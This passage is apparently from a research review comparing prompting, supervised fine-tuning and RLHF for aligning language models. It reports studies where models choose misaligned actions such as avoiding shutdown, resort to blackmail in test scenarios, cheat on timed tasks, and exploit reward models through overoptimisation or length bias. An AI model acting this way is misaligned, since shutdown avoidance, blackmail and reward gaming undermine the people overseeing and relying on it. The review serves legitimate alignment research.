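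*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) retested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. On the first question of each conversation, the prompt beat the finished assistant for only two base models, Llama 2 70B and the first version of Mistral 7B, both of which were in the original study. For stronger and newer models, the finished assistant scored clearly higher.

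Some of URIAL's success also came from how tokens were selected. Zhao and colleagues found that a later version of the Mistral 7B base model scored 6.52 with no examples when it always took the most probable next token, with a penalty for repetition. The full URIAL prompt raised this only to 6.99. Showing the three example answers without their questions gave 6.94, almost the full benefit. Pairing the questions with answers from unrelated kinds of task gave 4.13, much worse than no examples. The examples mainly seem to show the model what a good answer looks like, and a mismatched example teaches it the wrong thing.

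### Long conversations and misuse

A common objection to prompting is that it works on short benchmarks with cooperative users but fails in longer conversations or when a user pushes back. The MT-Bench scores support the objection about longer conversations, since each conversation includes a follow-up question.

| Model | Opening question, base with URIAL | Opening question, finished assistant | Follow-up, base with URIAL | Follow-up, finished assistant |
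|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

GPT-4's base model scored one point below the finished GPT-4 on the opening question and four points below it on the follow-up. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the prompt caused the weaker follow-up answers, because its examples all end after one answer. When they added two-turn examples, the best version closed roughly half of the follow-up gap for the two smaller models they tried. The other half may need training, though not necessarily reinforcement learning, since fine-tuning on the same examples used in the prompt also gave much better follow-up answers. These two-turn results are weak evidence about how a model would handle fifty turns in which a user keeps insisting on a false claim.

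The best evidence on misuse is still Anthropic's red-teaming study, in which the prompt's apparent benefit on fixed test questions did not hold up against human attackers. URIAL's near-perfect safety score also comes from fixed questions, so it probably overstates how well the prompt would resist someone who rephrases a request after each refusal. Anyone who runs an open base model can also delete the prompt.

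The objection is a good argument against prompting, and developers would be unwise to rely on a prompt for safety. But it doesn't fully make the case for RLHF, because rejection sampling, which uses no reinforcement learning, withstood the same attackers best.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n, which returns the highest-scoring of n answers, is the natural control for the reinforcement learning step because both methods can use the same reward model and start from the same SFT model.

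We can work out exactly how far best-of-n moves the output away from the SFT model's. Rank all the answers that the SFT model could give by reward, and let u be the probability that a random answer scores lower than a given one. A single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere between u = 0 and u = 1. For an answer at u to win, the other n − 1 draws must all land below it, which has probability u^(n−1), and any of the n draws could be the winner. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at u by n · u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the answers that best-of-n returns. Over those answers log u averages −1/n, so

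KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. The answers with the very highest reward become 16 times as likely as before, while an answer of median reward becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The divergence grows slowly after that, to 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. (The formula assumes that answers never tie. If the model often repeats itself, the true divergence is smaller.)

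In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality a reward model is meant to track changes as a language model is optimised harder against that reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the 6B reward model from the InstructGPT study as a simulated judge and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. The judge labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a 1.2B SFT model against the proxies, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked both rewards.

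As optimisation continued, the gold reward rose, reached a peak and then fell, even while the proxy reward was still climbing. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. A larger α means faster early gains, and a larger β means the proxy's errors outweigh those gains sooner. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and optimising beyond that point makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it at n = 60,000. Bigger proxy models and more comparisons both delayed the decline.

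### If reinforcement learning only matched best-of-n

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward. A model's output can drift in ways that raise the divergence without changing its quality, so this doesn't make reinforcement learning worse. Gao and colleagues also compared the methods at equal proxy reward, which is fairer, and the methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first produced less gold reward than best-of-n for the same proxy reward, but its gold reward later reached a higher peak.

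That higher peak is the main evidence in the experiment that reinforcement learning adds something of its own. If the peaks had been the same height, all of the benefit could have come from selecting good answers that the SFT model already gives, and reinforcement learning would only save the compute needed for sampling. Human feedback would still matter just as much, since best-of-n also depends on it. But it would be misleading to say that RLHF teaches a model good behaviour, and developers could measure most of a new reward model's benefit before training a model against it.

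A simulated judge can't establish how large the extra benefit is for people. The gold and proxy reward models came from the same family of language models, so they may share blind spots. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what they really want, so an answer that fools the judge counts as a good one.

More recent work suggests that best-of-n leaves little room for improvement at small divergences. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) model answer quality as normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that no method with a KL divergence of K can raise average quality by more than σ · √(2K). At the 1.84 nats of best-of-16, the limit is 1.92σ. Best-of-16 with a perfect judge raises average quality by 1.77σ, or 92% of that limit. If answer quality does follow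 this distribution, reinforcement learning held to the same divergence could do only slightly better. It can, however, diverge further, as it did in the 2022 experiments.

But the comparison data limit how much of that extra divergence is useful. In the same model, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of K or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70B reward model as the judge, proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation, and it held both for best-of-n and for directly reweighting a fixed set of answers by their reward. They did not run PPO, and their starting model had already been post-trained, so the experiment supports the theory of selection more than it tests RLHF.

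Over-optimisation remains a risk without reinforcement learning. It occurs with best-of-n sampling, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the win rates of models trained with methods such as DPO follow the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning.

### Base models that have read assistants' answers

A prompted base model is a fair control only if its training hasn't taught it to be an assistant. That was a reasonable assumption for GPT-3, but web text collected since late 2022 contains ChatGPT answers, including refusals, and a lot of writing about how AI assistants behave. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model and warns that nobody can rule out that Llama or Mistral was trained on such text.

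Base models refuse many harmful requests even without RLHF. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%, while both refused about 3% of harmless requests. Fine-tuning therefore raised the refusal rate by 42 percentage points, about half the effect that the chat models alone would suggest. In the two newer base models, the refusals often read like a chat model's and depended on the same internal signal. LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests, but bluntly or by claiming not to understand. Leaked ChatGPT transcripts are thus a plausible source of the polished refusals, but they can't fully explain why base models refuse. Refusal rates also depend heavily on the prompt. In a test reported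 in the discussion below the post, Pythia 12B, another older base model, refused 13% of the time with a bare template and 100% with a sentence describing a helpful and polite assistant.

Some developers now deliberately include assistant data in base-model training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, lists the full contents of its midtraining, a late phase of base-model training on selected text. About 6% of the 100 billion tokens are instruction data, including examples that an earlier project collected for SFT, and another 8% are reasoning traces. The stated purpose is to prepare the model for post-training. The base model has therefore already had a little of the training that a control arm is supposed to lack. The amount also varies between model families. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes Qwen3 base models as already writing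 orderly, detailed answers, while Llama 3 base models tend to loop or echo the prompt, so the same post-training could appear to achieve much more on Llama than on Qwen.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present what may be the cleanest untreated model available, a 13B base model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a twin with the same architecture and amount of computation on modern web text. They turned the old-text model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on material from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then applying DPO with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. During DPO, the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Since leaked chat transcripts can't explain this rise, it is good evidence that preference optimisation can add something a base model lacks. The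 training also affected style, as a smaller version of the model wrote in listicles afterwards, presumably because the judge preferred them. However, the judge was an AI, so the model received no RLHF in the strict sense. The filter also missed some later text, since the model can produce information about the United Nations. The public release includes the modern twin only as a base model, so outside researchers would have to apply the same fine-tuning and DPO to it to learn how much the web text contributes.

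### Alignment pretraining

If web text can make a base model behave more like an assistant by accident, developers might do it deliberately. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9B-parameter models from scratch on text that differed in its coverage of AI. One used ordinary web text, and another used the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including invented news articles, research papers and film plots. One model's documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well.

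The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions in which an AI must choose between an aligned action and a tempting misaligned one, such as avoiding a shutdown. Of these questions, 2,671 came mostly from articles, and the researchers had written the synthetic documents around their scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

| What the base model read | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
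|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had a very large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions, so the model had not just memorised answers. The arm with misaligned documents serves as a control because it received the same amount of synthetic text about AI. It did not improve, so the content of the documents made the difference at this stage.

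The gap remained after all four models went through the same SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training data included aligned documents. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked almost as well, with a final rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. Adding them lowered average scores on seven capability tests by two to four points.

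On these questions, 1% of the pretraining text had a larger effect than all of post-training. As Tice and colleagues point out, post-training's safety examples dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous requests, while the questions dealt with deception and power-seeking, so the comparison counts less against post-training. After post-training, the model trained on text about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, which simple imitation doesn't explain. Choosing between two written options is also an easy test, and it may measure what a model predicts an AI would say more than what the model would do.

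OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tried the documents on a more capable model with harder tests. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the aligned documents and another on as many misaligned ones. A third copy skipped this step. All three then had the same reasoning training, which consisted of SFT and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden the effect of the documents.

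On the original multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together than in the earlier study. In chat tests on topics such as deception and blackmail, the version trained on text about aligned AI and the one trained on text about misaligned AI mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. Training on any text about alignment may have helped more than the examples of good behaviour in particular. In agentic tests, where the model acts over several steps and can cheat or break rules in secret, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

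OpenAI didn't repeat the experiment exactly. It used fewer documents, added them later and trained its model much more heavily afterwards. Still, the effect disappeared on tests that are closer to real use than the ones where it was large, so alignment pretraining can't yet replace training on behaviour. We also can't tell from the two studies how it compares with RLHF, because neither included a model trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences.

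## Whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning does the work

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 without RLHF, using supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. In 2022 users noticed that the model's answers were strangely uniform. For example, it strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. One user described this as mode collapse, a loss of variety in a model's output, and mistakenly blamed RLHF. That explanation circulated for months without challenge.

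Researchers later compared the model with its base model, code-davinci-002, and with text-davinci-003, an RLHF model that OpenAI had trained with PPO. Text-davinci-003 did not converge on 97, and across the handful of prompts they tried, none of the three models consistently gave the least varied answers. This is only weak evidence that RLHF preserves variety, because a model can use different words each time and still write much the same poem. At least one user found text-davinci-003's poetry more monotonous than its predecessor's. The SFT model was also trained on highly rated examples from a mix of earlier models. If any of those had gone through RLHF, SFT could have copied a habit that reinforcement learning had created. The same uncertainty affects many comparisons of the two stages, because SFT examples now often come from fully trained assistants.

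### Loss of variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran a controlled test of how RLHF affects the diversity of a model's outputs. They fine-tuned a 7B Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it further with PPO against a reward model built from about 64,000 human comparisons. Both models wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of any one post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the fine-tuned model's. A third measure, which tracks how often the outputs contradict or imply one another, showed no real difference.

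Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike after RLHF. Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model did not have this effect, so the reward model can't be the whole cause, and reinforcement learning probably contributes. A stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to its SFT starting point, reduced quality and variety. In initial experiments on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety, but they suspect that their measures suit only short outputs.

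SFT can reduce variety even more than this. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured diversity across 15 tasks in the 7B versions of Olmo 3, whose developers release a checkpoint after every stage. The Think models, which learn to reason at length by imitating 2.3 million examples from two teacher models, lost 62% of the base model's semantic diversity during SFT and another 4% during DPO, then regained 4% during reinforcement learning. The Instruct models, which imitated a wider range of sources, lost 38% during SFT, 23% during DPO and 5% during reinforcement learning. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its diversity.

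Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used checkable rewards, so these results don't contradict what Kirk and colleagues found for RLHF. They suggest that training on narrow examples can collapse a model's output before any preference training begins. The Instruct line's SFT started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, so its 38% loss is what remained after broader data had partly reversed a larger loss.

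### The opinions a model expresses

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked how the opinions models express change during training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 base models (3B and 8B) and Qwen 3 base models (4B and 8B) on one of two public datasets, then trained them further with PPO, DPO or SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. At intervals, the models answered 550 contested questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. A shift of 0.20 towards support means the average probability of a supportive answer rose by 20 percentage points during a training stage.

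SFT changed the models' stances quickly. On immigration, Llama 3 3B moved 0.38 towards neutral after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. The same base model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks and answers, moved 0.15 towards support and hardly at all towards neutral. Both datasets are mostly used to teach instruction following, but they also taught the models stances. Of the relevant WildChat conversations, 72.3% were neutral, and in a sample of those, 62% were refusals in the style of GPT-3.5. OpenAI had trained the ChatGPT version of GPT-3.5 with RLHF, so some of the neutrality that SFT taught here may have come from RLHF.

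For the preference stage, Bhatia and colleagues used UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from AI, and Anthropic's human comparisons from 2022. Their UltraFeedback results only partly support their conclusion that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift". No stance on abortion moved by more than 0.13, but PPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.20 and SimPO raised it by 0.27, mostly by replacing neutral answers. Both shifts are larger than the 0.15 shift on immigration after SFT on Alpaca, which the paper treats as a real effect. The preference stage still usually changed stances less than SFT did.

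The researchers suspected that the datasets caused the weak effect. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers take nearly the same stance and differ in length or tone, so they provide little signal for changing the model's opinions. To test this, the researchers had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one run they labelled the supportive answers as preferred, and in the other they reversed the labels. The table gives the results for Llama 3 3B on immigration.

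| SFT data | Method | Shift towards support when support is preferred | Shift towards opposition when opposition is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| WildChat | DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| WildChat | SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Alpaca | PPO | +0.07 | +0.37 |
| Alpaca | DPO | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Alpaca | SimPO | +0.06 | −0.02 |

After fine-tuning on WildChat, DPO changed the model's opinions a great deal, while PPO barely changed them. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may also have mattered, because it was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO.

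PPO shifted opinions more after SFT on Alpaca, moving the model 0.37 towards opposing immigration and 0.54 towards opposing progressive economic policies. These figures need checking because the paper lists identical Alpaca shifts for Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B on every topic, so one set is presumably a copying error. Even without the Alpaca results, the DPO runs show that preference training can replace opinions from SFT when the comparisons reward different ones. The small shifts with standard datasets reflect those datasets more than the training method.

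### SFT-only versions of Gemini

The most direct test on current commercial models comes from Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research note from June 2026. The researchers took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and fine-tuned them only on Google's SFT data. They compared the results with the production versions, which had also gone through later training stages, including reinforcement learning.

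The tests covered unsafe answers, refusals of harmless requests, and dilemmas in which a model can choose a misaligned action. In another test, the model had to speed up an algorithm timed by a script it could not edit, and an AI judge counted how often the model cheated. Google DeepMind's researchers also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The SFT-only and production models scored about the same across these tests. The researchers had not expected this and now plan to work on safety at the SFT stage.

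This is strong evidence that the later stages added little to these scores, but it doesn't establish that SFT produced them, because the researchers did not report how the pretrained models behaved before SFT. They credit SFT alone in the note's title but credit pretraining and SFT together in its text. The difference matters because, in the alignment pretraining experiments, a small change in the pretraining text had a large effect on how models responded to some of the same kinds of dilemma.

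The similarity also has several possible explanations. One reader suggested in the comments that Google's safety-related reinforcement learning may have been weak, in which case another developer's might do much more. The later stages also include more than RLHF, and some of their effects could cancel out. The note describes the scores as similar without stating how large a difference the tests could have missed. It warns against applying the result to other model families and says the result could change in future versions of Gemini.

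### What SFT examples carry over from their authors

In a follow-up of 14 June 2026, Google DeepMind examined why removing bad examples from SFT data often fails to remove the bad behaviour. The researchers trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and varied only which model had written the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had written them, the trained model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Olmo's original answers to the same prompts produced neither trait. With answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, the trained model's scores moved towards those of whichever model had written the answers.

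Filtering out prompts had surprisingly little effect. About 7% of the prompts had an answer that mentioned a date. When the researchers dropped these prompts from the Gemini-written data, the confusion about dates hardly changed, but when they kept the prompts and substituted Olmo's answers, it went away. They found the same pattern for blackmail with the 5% of prompts that involved role-play. A third trait, expressing distress when a user repeatedly says the model is wrong, depended more on the prompts than on which model had answered them.

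An SFT-only model can therefore acquire behaviour from a model trained with reinforcement learning, even if none of its examples visibly show that behaviour. The researchers note that once a teacher model has a trait, for instance from reinforcement learning, later models can acquire it more easily. If earlier Gemini models wrote much of the SFT data, some of the effect attributed to SFT in the June comparison may come from reinforcement learning in a previous generation. Neither post describes the data in enough detail to tell. A cleaner control would be trained only on examples written by people, as InstructGPT's SFT arm was.

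### Safety at each stage of open models

Olmo 3 also provides the untrained arm that the Gemini comparison lacks. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave Olmo 3's 7B checkpoints harmful requests from two benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each final answer gave real help. The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
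|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after DPO and reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after DPO and reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT accounts for all of the Instruct line's improvement on both benchmarks, and the later stages made the model somewhat less safe. On AILuminate, its rate of unsafe answers doubled between SFT and the final version. DPO raised the rate in both lines. This is the clearest evidence that SFT can make a model safer on its own, but the last stage of this recipe used checkable rewards and no model of human preferences. The base model had also already been trained on some instruction data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) likewise concludes that models acquire most of their safety during instruction tuning. But its instruction-tuned checkpoints include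 Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with both SFT and DPO, so the comparison doesn't separate the two.

How much credit SFT and reinforcement learning each get also depends on which comes first. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) trained a vision-language model to resist jailbreaks. The starting model answered safely 43.9% of the time. SFT alone raised this to 90.2%, reinforcement learning alone raised it to 81.6%, and the two together brought it close to 100%. Reinforcement learning therefore added about 38 points on its own but could add at most ten after SFT.

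Reinforcement learning without SFT doesn't reliably reduce unsafe responses. Latif and colleagues also tested Olmo 3 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% for the model rewarded for following precise instructions to 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks, which was higher than the base model's rate.

Two models with similar scores after SFT can also respond differently to the next stage. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a model on web text and another on safety material at the end of pretraining, then gave both the same SFT and DPO. The copy trained on safety material refused slightly less often after SFT, but its refusal rate fell less during DPO and ended higher. Ranking the final models by their safety scores after SFT would have put them in the wrong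 order.

SFT can also undo safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that further SFT on other tasks made already safe models substantially more harmful, while reinforcement learning with checkable rewards left their safety about the same. Some behaviours change mostly after SFT. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that high-confidence errors made up 3.83% of answers from the final version of Tülu 3 8B, 13.7 times the base model's share and 37% above the share after DPO. Tülu 3's last training stage also used checkable rewards, so these results concern reinforcement learning in general more than RLHF.

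### Where judging is easier than writing

Most of the evidence for reinforcement learning concerns the quality of answers. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4 compare outputs from the SFT, best-of-16 and RLHF models with reference answers, on tasks like those used in training and on less familiar ones. RLHF beat SFT on every test. In summarisation, all three methods lost a similar amount of quality when the test moved from Reddit posts to news articles, and best-of-16 beat RLHF on both.

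RLHF also beat best-of-16 on general instructions. Its quality fell about as much as SFT's on a moderately different set of requests, but much less than SFT's on instructions with several dependent steps. Kirk and colleagues conclude that RLHF generalises better, but this is clearly true only on that hardest test. Their instruction-following SFT model was also trained to imitate answers from text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, so the control already had some of RLHF's benefits.

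It isn't obvious why reinforcement learning should help at all. A reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond the comparisons it learned from, and the responses that a language model samples during training add none. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under ideal conditions the detour through a reward model changes nothing. Suppose we skip the reward model and choose the language model π̂ that minimises

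average of − log σ( log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) )

This is the reward model's loss from the beginning, with log-probabilities in place of rewards. Now suppose we fit a reward model instead, and that it can represent exactly the same set of functions. It faces the same minimisation problem, so it arrives at r̂(x, y) = log π̂(y | x). Reinforcement learning on this reward, with a bonus for varied output in place of the KL penalty, has its optimum where

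π(y | x) is proportional to e^( r̂(x, y) ) = π̂(y | x)

which is the model we could have trained directly. A similar proof covers DPO and RLHF with a KL penalty.

In practice, the two routes gave different results. The researchers trained 1.4B models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same comparisons, loss function and training settings. They compared ordinary DPO, which trains on the fixed comparisons, with online DPO, in which the model writes 25 new summaries per post, a reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the best and worst. GPT-4o rated the SFT model's summaries above human-written ones 26.2% of the time. Ordinary DPO raised this to 49.7%, and online DPO from the same starting point raised it to 56.1%. Applying online DPO to the finished DPO model raised its rate to 59.3%, without any new human data.

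*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* explains the difference by arguing that judging an answer can be easier than writing one. If a fairly simple rule can recognise a good summary, a reward model can learn that rule from limited data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among language models that do well by some simple rule, a much smaller set than all possible language models. Direct training has to search the full set using the same comparisons.

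The researchers tested this with tasks on which judging should be no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, online DPO improved on ordinary DPO by only 1.3 points. In another test, the reward measured how much of a hidden reference summary the model reproduced, so a perfect judge would need the reference and could write a perfect summary by copying it. Online DPO's advantage disappeared there too. They also tested five other explanations, such as a special benefit from training on a model's own output, and none accounted for the full pattern.

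This is a good explanation, and the two tests could easily have refuted it. But both arms used preference data, so the experiment is better evidence of reinforcement learning's advantage over DPO than of its advantage over SFT. Ordinary DPO accounted for more than 23 of the 33 points between SFT and the best model. The explanation also requires only that the rule be easy to learn. A reward model could learn to favour long answers as easily as accurate ones, and reinforcement learning would then optimise for length just as well.

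### A critic stronger than the teacher

Poor SFT examples can also make reinforcement learning look better than it is in a comparison. Many open models were trained on SFT examples written by one AI system and then on preferences between answers chosen by another. Often GPT-3.5 wrote the examples and the stronger GPT-4 chose between the answers. Any gain from the preference stage could then come from the method or from access to a better model.

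Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, separated these explanations by using GPT-4 as the teacher, the critic, or both. They used the same set of user requests in every arm and measured how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to those of text-davinci-003. In the standard arm, models learned to imitate GPT-3.5 on 10% of the requests, then were trained with DPO on the rest, with GPT-4 as the critic. For most base models, this scored more than ten points higher than imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But models that only imitated GPT-4 did as well as the standard arm or better. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, the preference stage added little or nothing. The researchers saw the same pattern with Claude in place of GPT-4.

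The design favoured the preference stage because the critic was also the final judge, so those models had trained on the same preferences that later decided their score. Sharma and colleagues also ran a smaller test with PPO on Mistral 7B. PPO added 3.4 points to the GPT-3.5 imitator, compared with 14.4 for DPO and about 20 for imitating GPT-4. They had a limited computing budget for this test and think PPO could have done better, so the result is weak evidence against PPO.

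A toy example in the paper shows how imitation can outperform preference training. There are 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Preference training compares answers the student already gives, almost none of which are very good, so the student improves but remains well below the teacher. Imitation brings the student to the teacher's level. Preference training falls short here because ideal RLHF, according to its formula, only reweights what the starting model could already write.

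The base model also limits the gain. The researchers trained Llama 7B on comparisons of Mistral 7B's answers, and Mistral 7B on comparisons of Llama's. Each model's win rate stayed close to what it had reached with its own answers, with Llama's going from 45.0% to 47.6% and Mistral's from 71.1% to 68.5%. The apparent gain from a preference stage may therefore depend more on the base model than on whose answers the critic compared.

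Sharma and colleagues caution against extending their result to human feedback. A strong AI model can write an answer about as well as it can judge one, but people are often better at judging. Contractors who have to write thousands of demonstrations may keep them short or lack the necessary knowledge, and still recognise a better answer when they see it. RLHF would then have a genuine advantage over SFT on human demonstrations, and part of InstructGPT's win over its SFT model would reflect the quality of the rather short demonstrations that model was trained on.

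Developers of the strongest models have no better model to imitate, but they can have people rate their own models' outputs and then fine-tune on the best ones. OpenAI did roughly this with text-davinci-002. Comparing such a model with an RLHF model that had the same starting point, prompts and human ratings would show what reinforcement learning adds beyond SFT. Comparing text-davinci-002 with its RLHF successor, text-davinci-003, could not show this because outsiders did not know what data each was trained on.

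## Whether the gains survive matched style and meaningless rewards

Most evidence for reinforcement learning consists of win rates, which better presentation alone can raise. If RLHF improved only presentation, its advantage should disappear when judges compare answers of similar style, and rewarding style alone should produce the same advantage. Researchers have tested both predictions, mainly using length, the easiest part of style to measure.

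### What comparisons teach a reward model

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, studied what a reward model learns from Anthropic's public set of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They took two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. One had trained on three other datasets, and the other on those three plus Anthropic's, so the first served as the control. GPT-4 Turbo then marked every dialogue for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the features that the comparisons were meant to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were incidental. The researchers fitted each model's scores with

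r = α + sum of ( β · f ) + error

where f is 1 if a dialogue has a feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α is a constant for each prompt. The coefficient β is the number of points a feature adds to the reward when the other features stay the same.

In the control model, harmlessness lowered the reward by 0.85 points. In the model also trained on Anthropic's comparisons, harmlessness raised the reward by 2.09 points, while the effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. On the Bradley–Terry scale, 2.09 points predicts an 89% preference for the harmless answer, and 0.81 predicts a 69% preference for the eloquent one. The comparisons taught the model something about harm, but it still favored eloquent answers.

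The second model agreed with the human choice on 74% of pairs, up from 57% for the control. Noise in the human labels may explain some of the remaining 26%. In 73% of all pairs, GPT-4 Turbo gave both answers the same yes-or-no marks for helpfulness and harmlessness. Such marks are crude, but the intended features evidently leave many choices unexplained, and a reward model can use incidental features to predict those choices. Revel and colleagues also had another model reword a sample of the answers without changing their meaning, and agreement with the human choices fell by three points. The odds of a new error rose by about 13% when the preferred answer became less positive in tone, and by about 12% when the rejected one became more positive. These effects are small, but the rewording would not have affected a reward model that responded only to meaning.

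Length has a larger effect. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) examined three datasets meant to teach helpfulness. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Stack pairs answers from the Stack Exchange forums by their upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues in which an AI wrote one answer to be better and one to be worse.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
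| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy after balancing the training pairs for length | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation of the standard reward model's score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, a rule based only on length achieves half of the reward model's advantage over guessing. When the researchers removed pairs until longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones in the training data, the WebGPT reward model did little better than chance. The models for the other two datasets lost accuracy but had clearly learned something besides length.

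People chose the longer WebGPT answer only slightly more than half the time, but the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues found a likely reason by tracking the model's confidence on each pair during training. Its confidence stayed close to zero on most pairs. On the few pairs it ranked confidently, it mostly favored the longer answer, including when it was wrong. A reward model can therefore learn a strong preference for length from labels that only weakly favor it.

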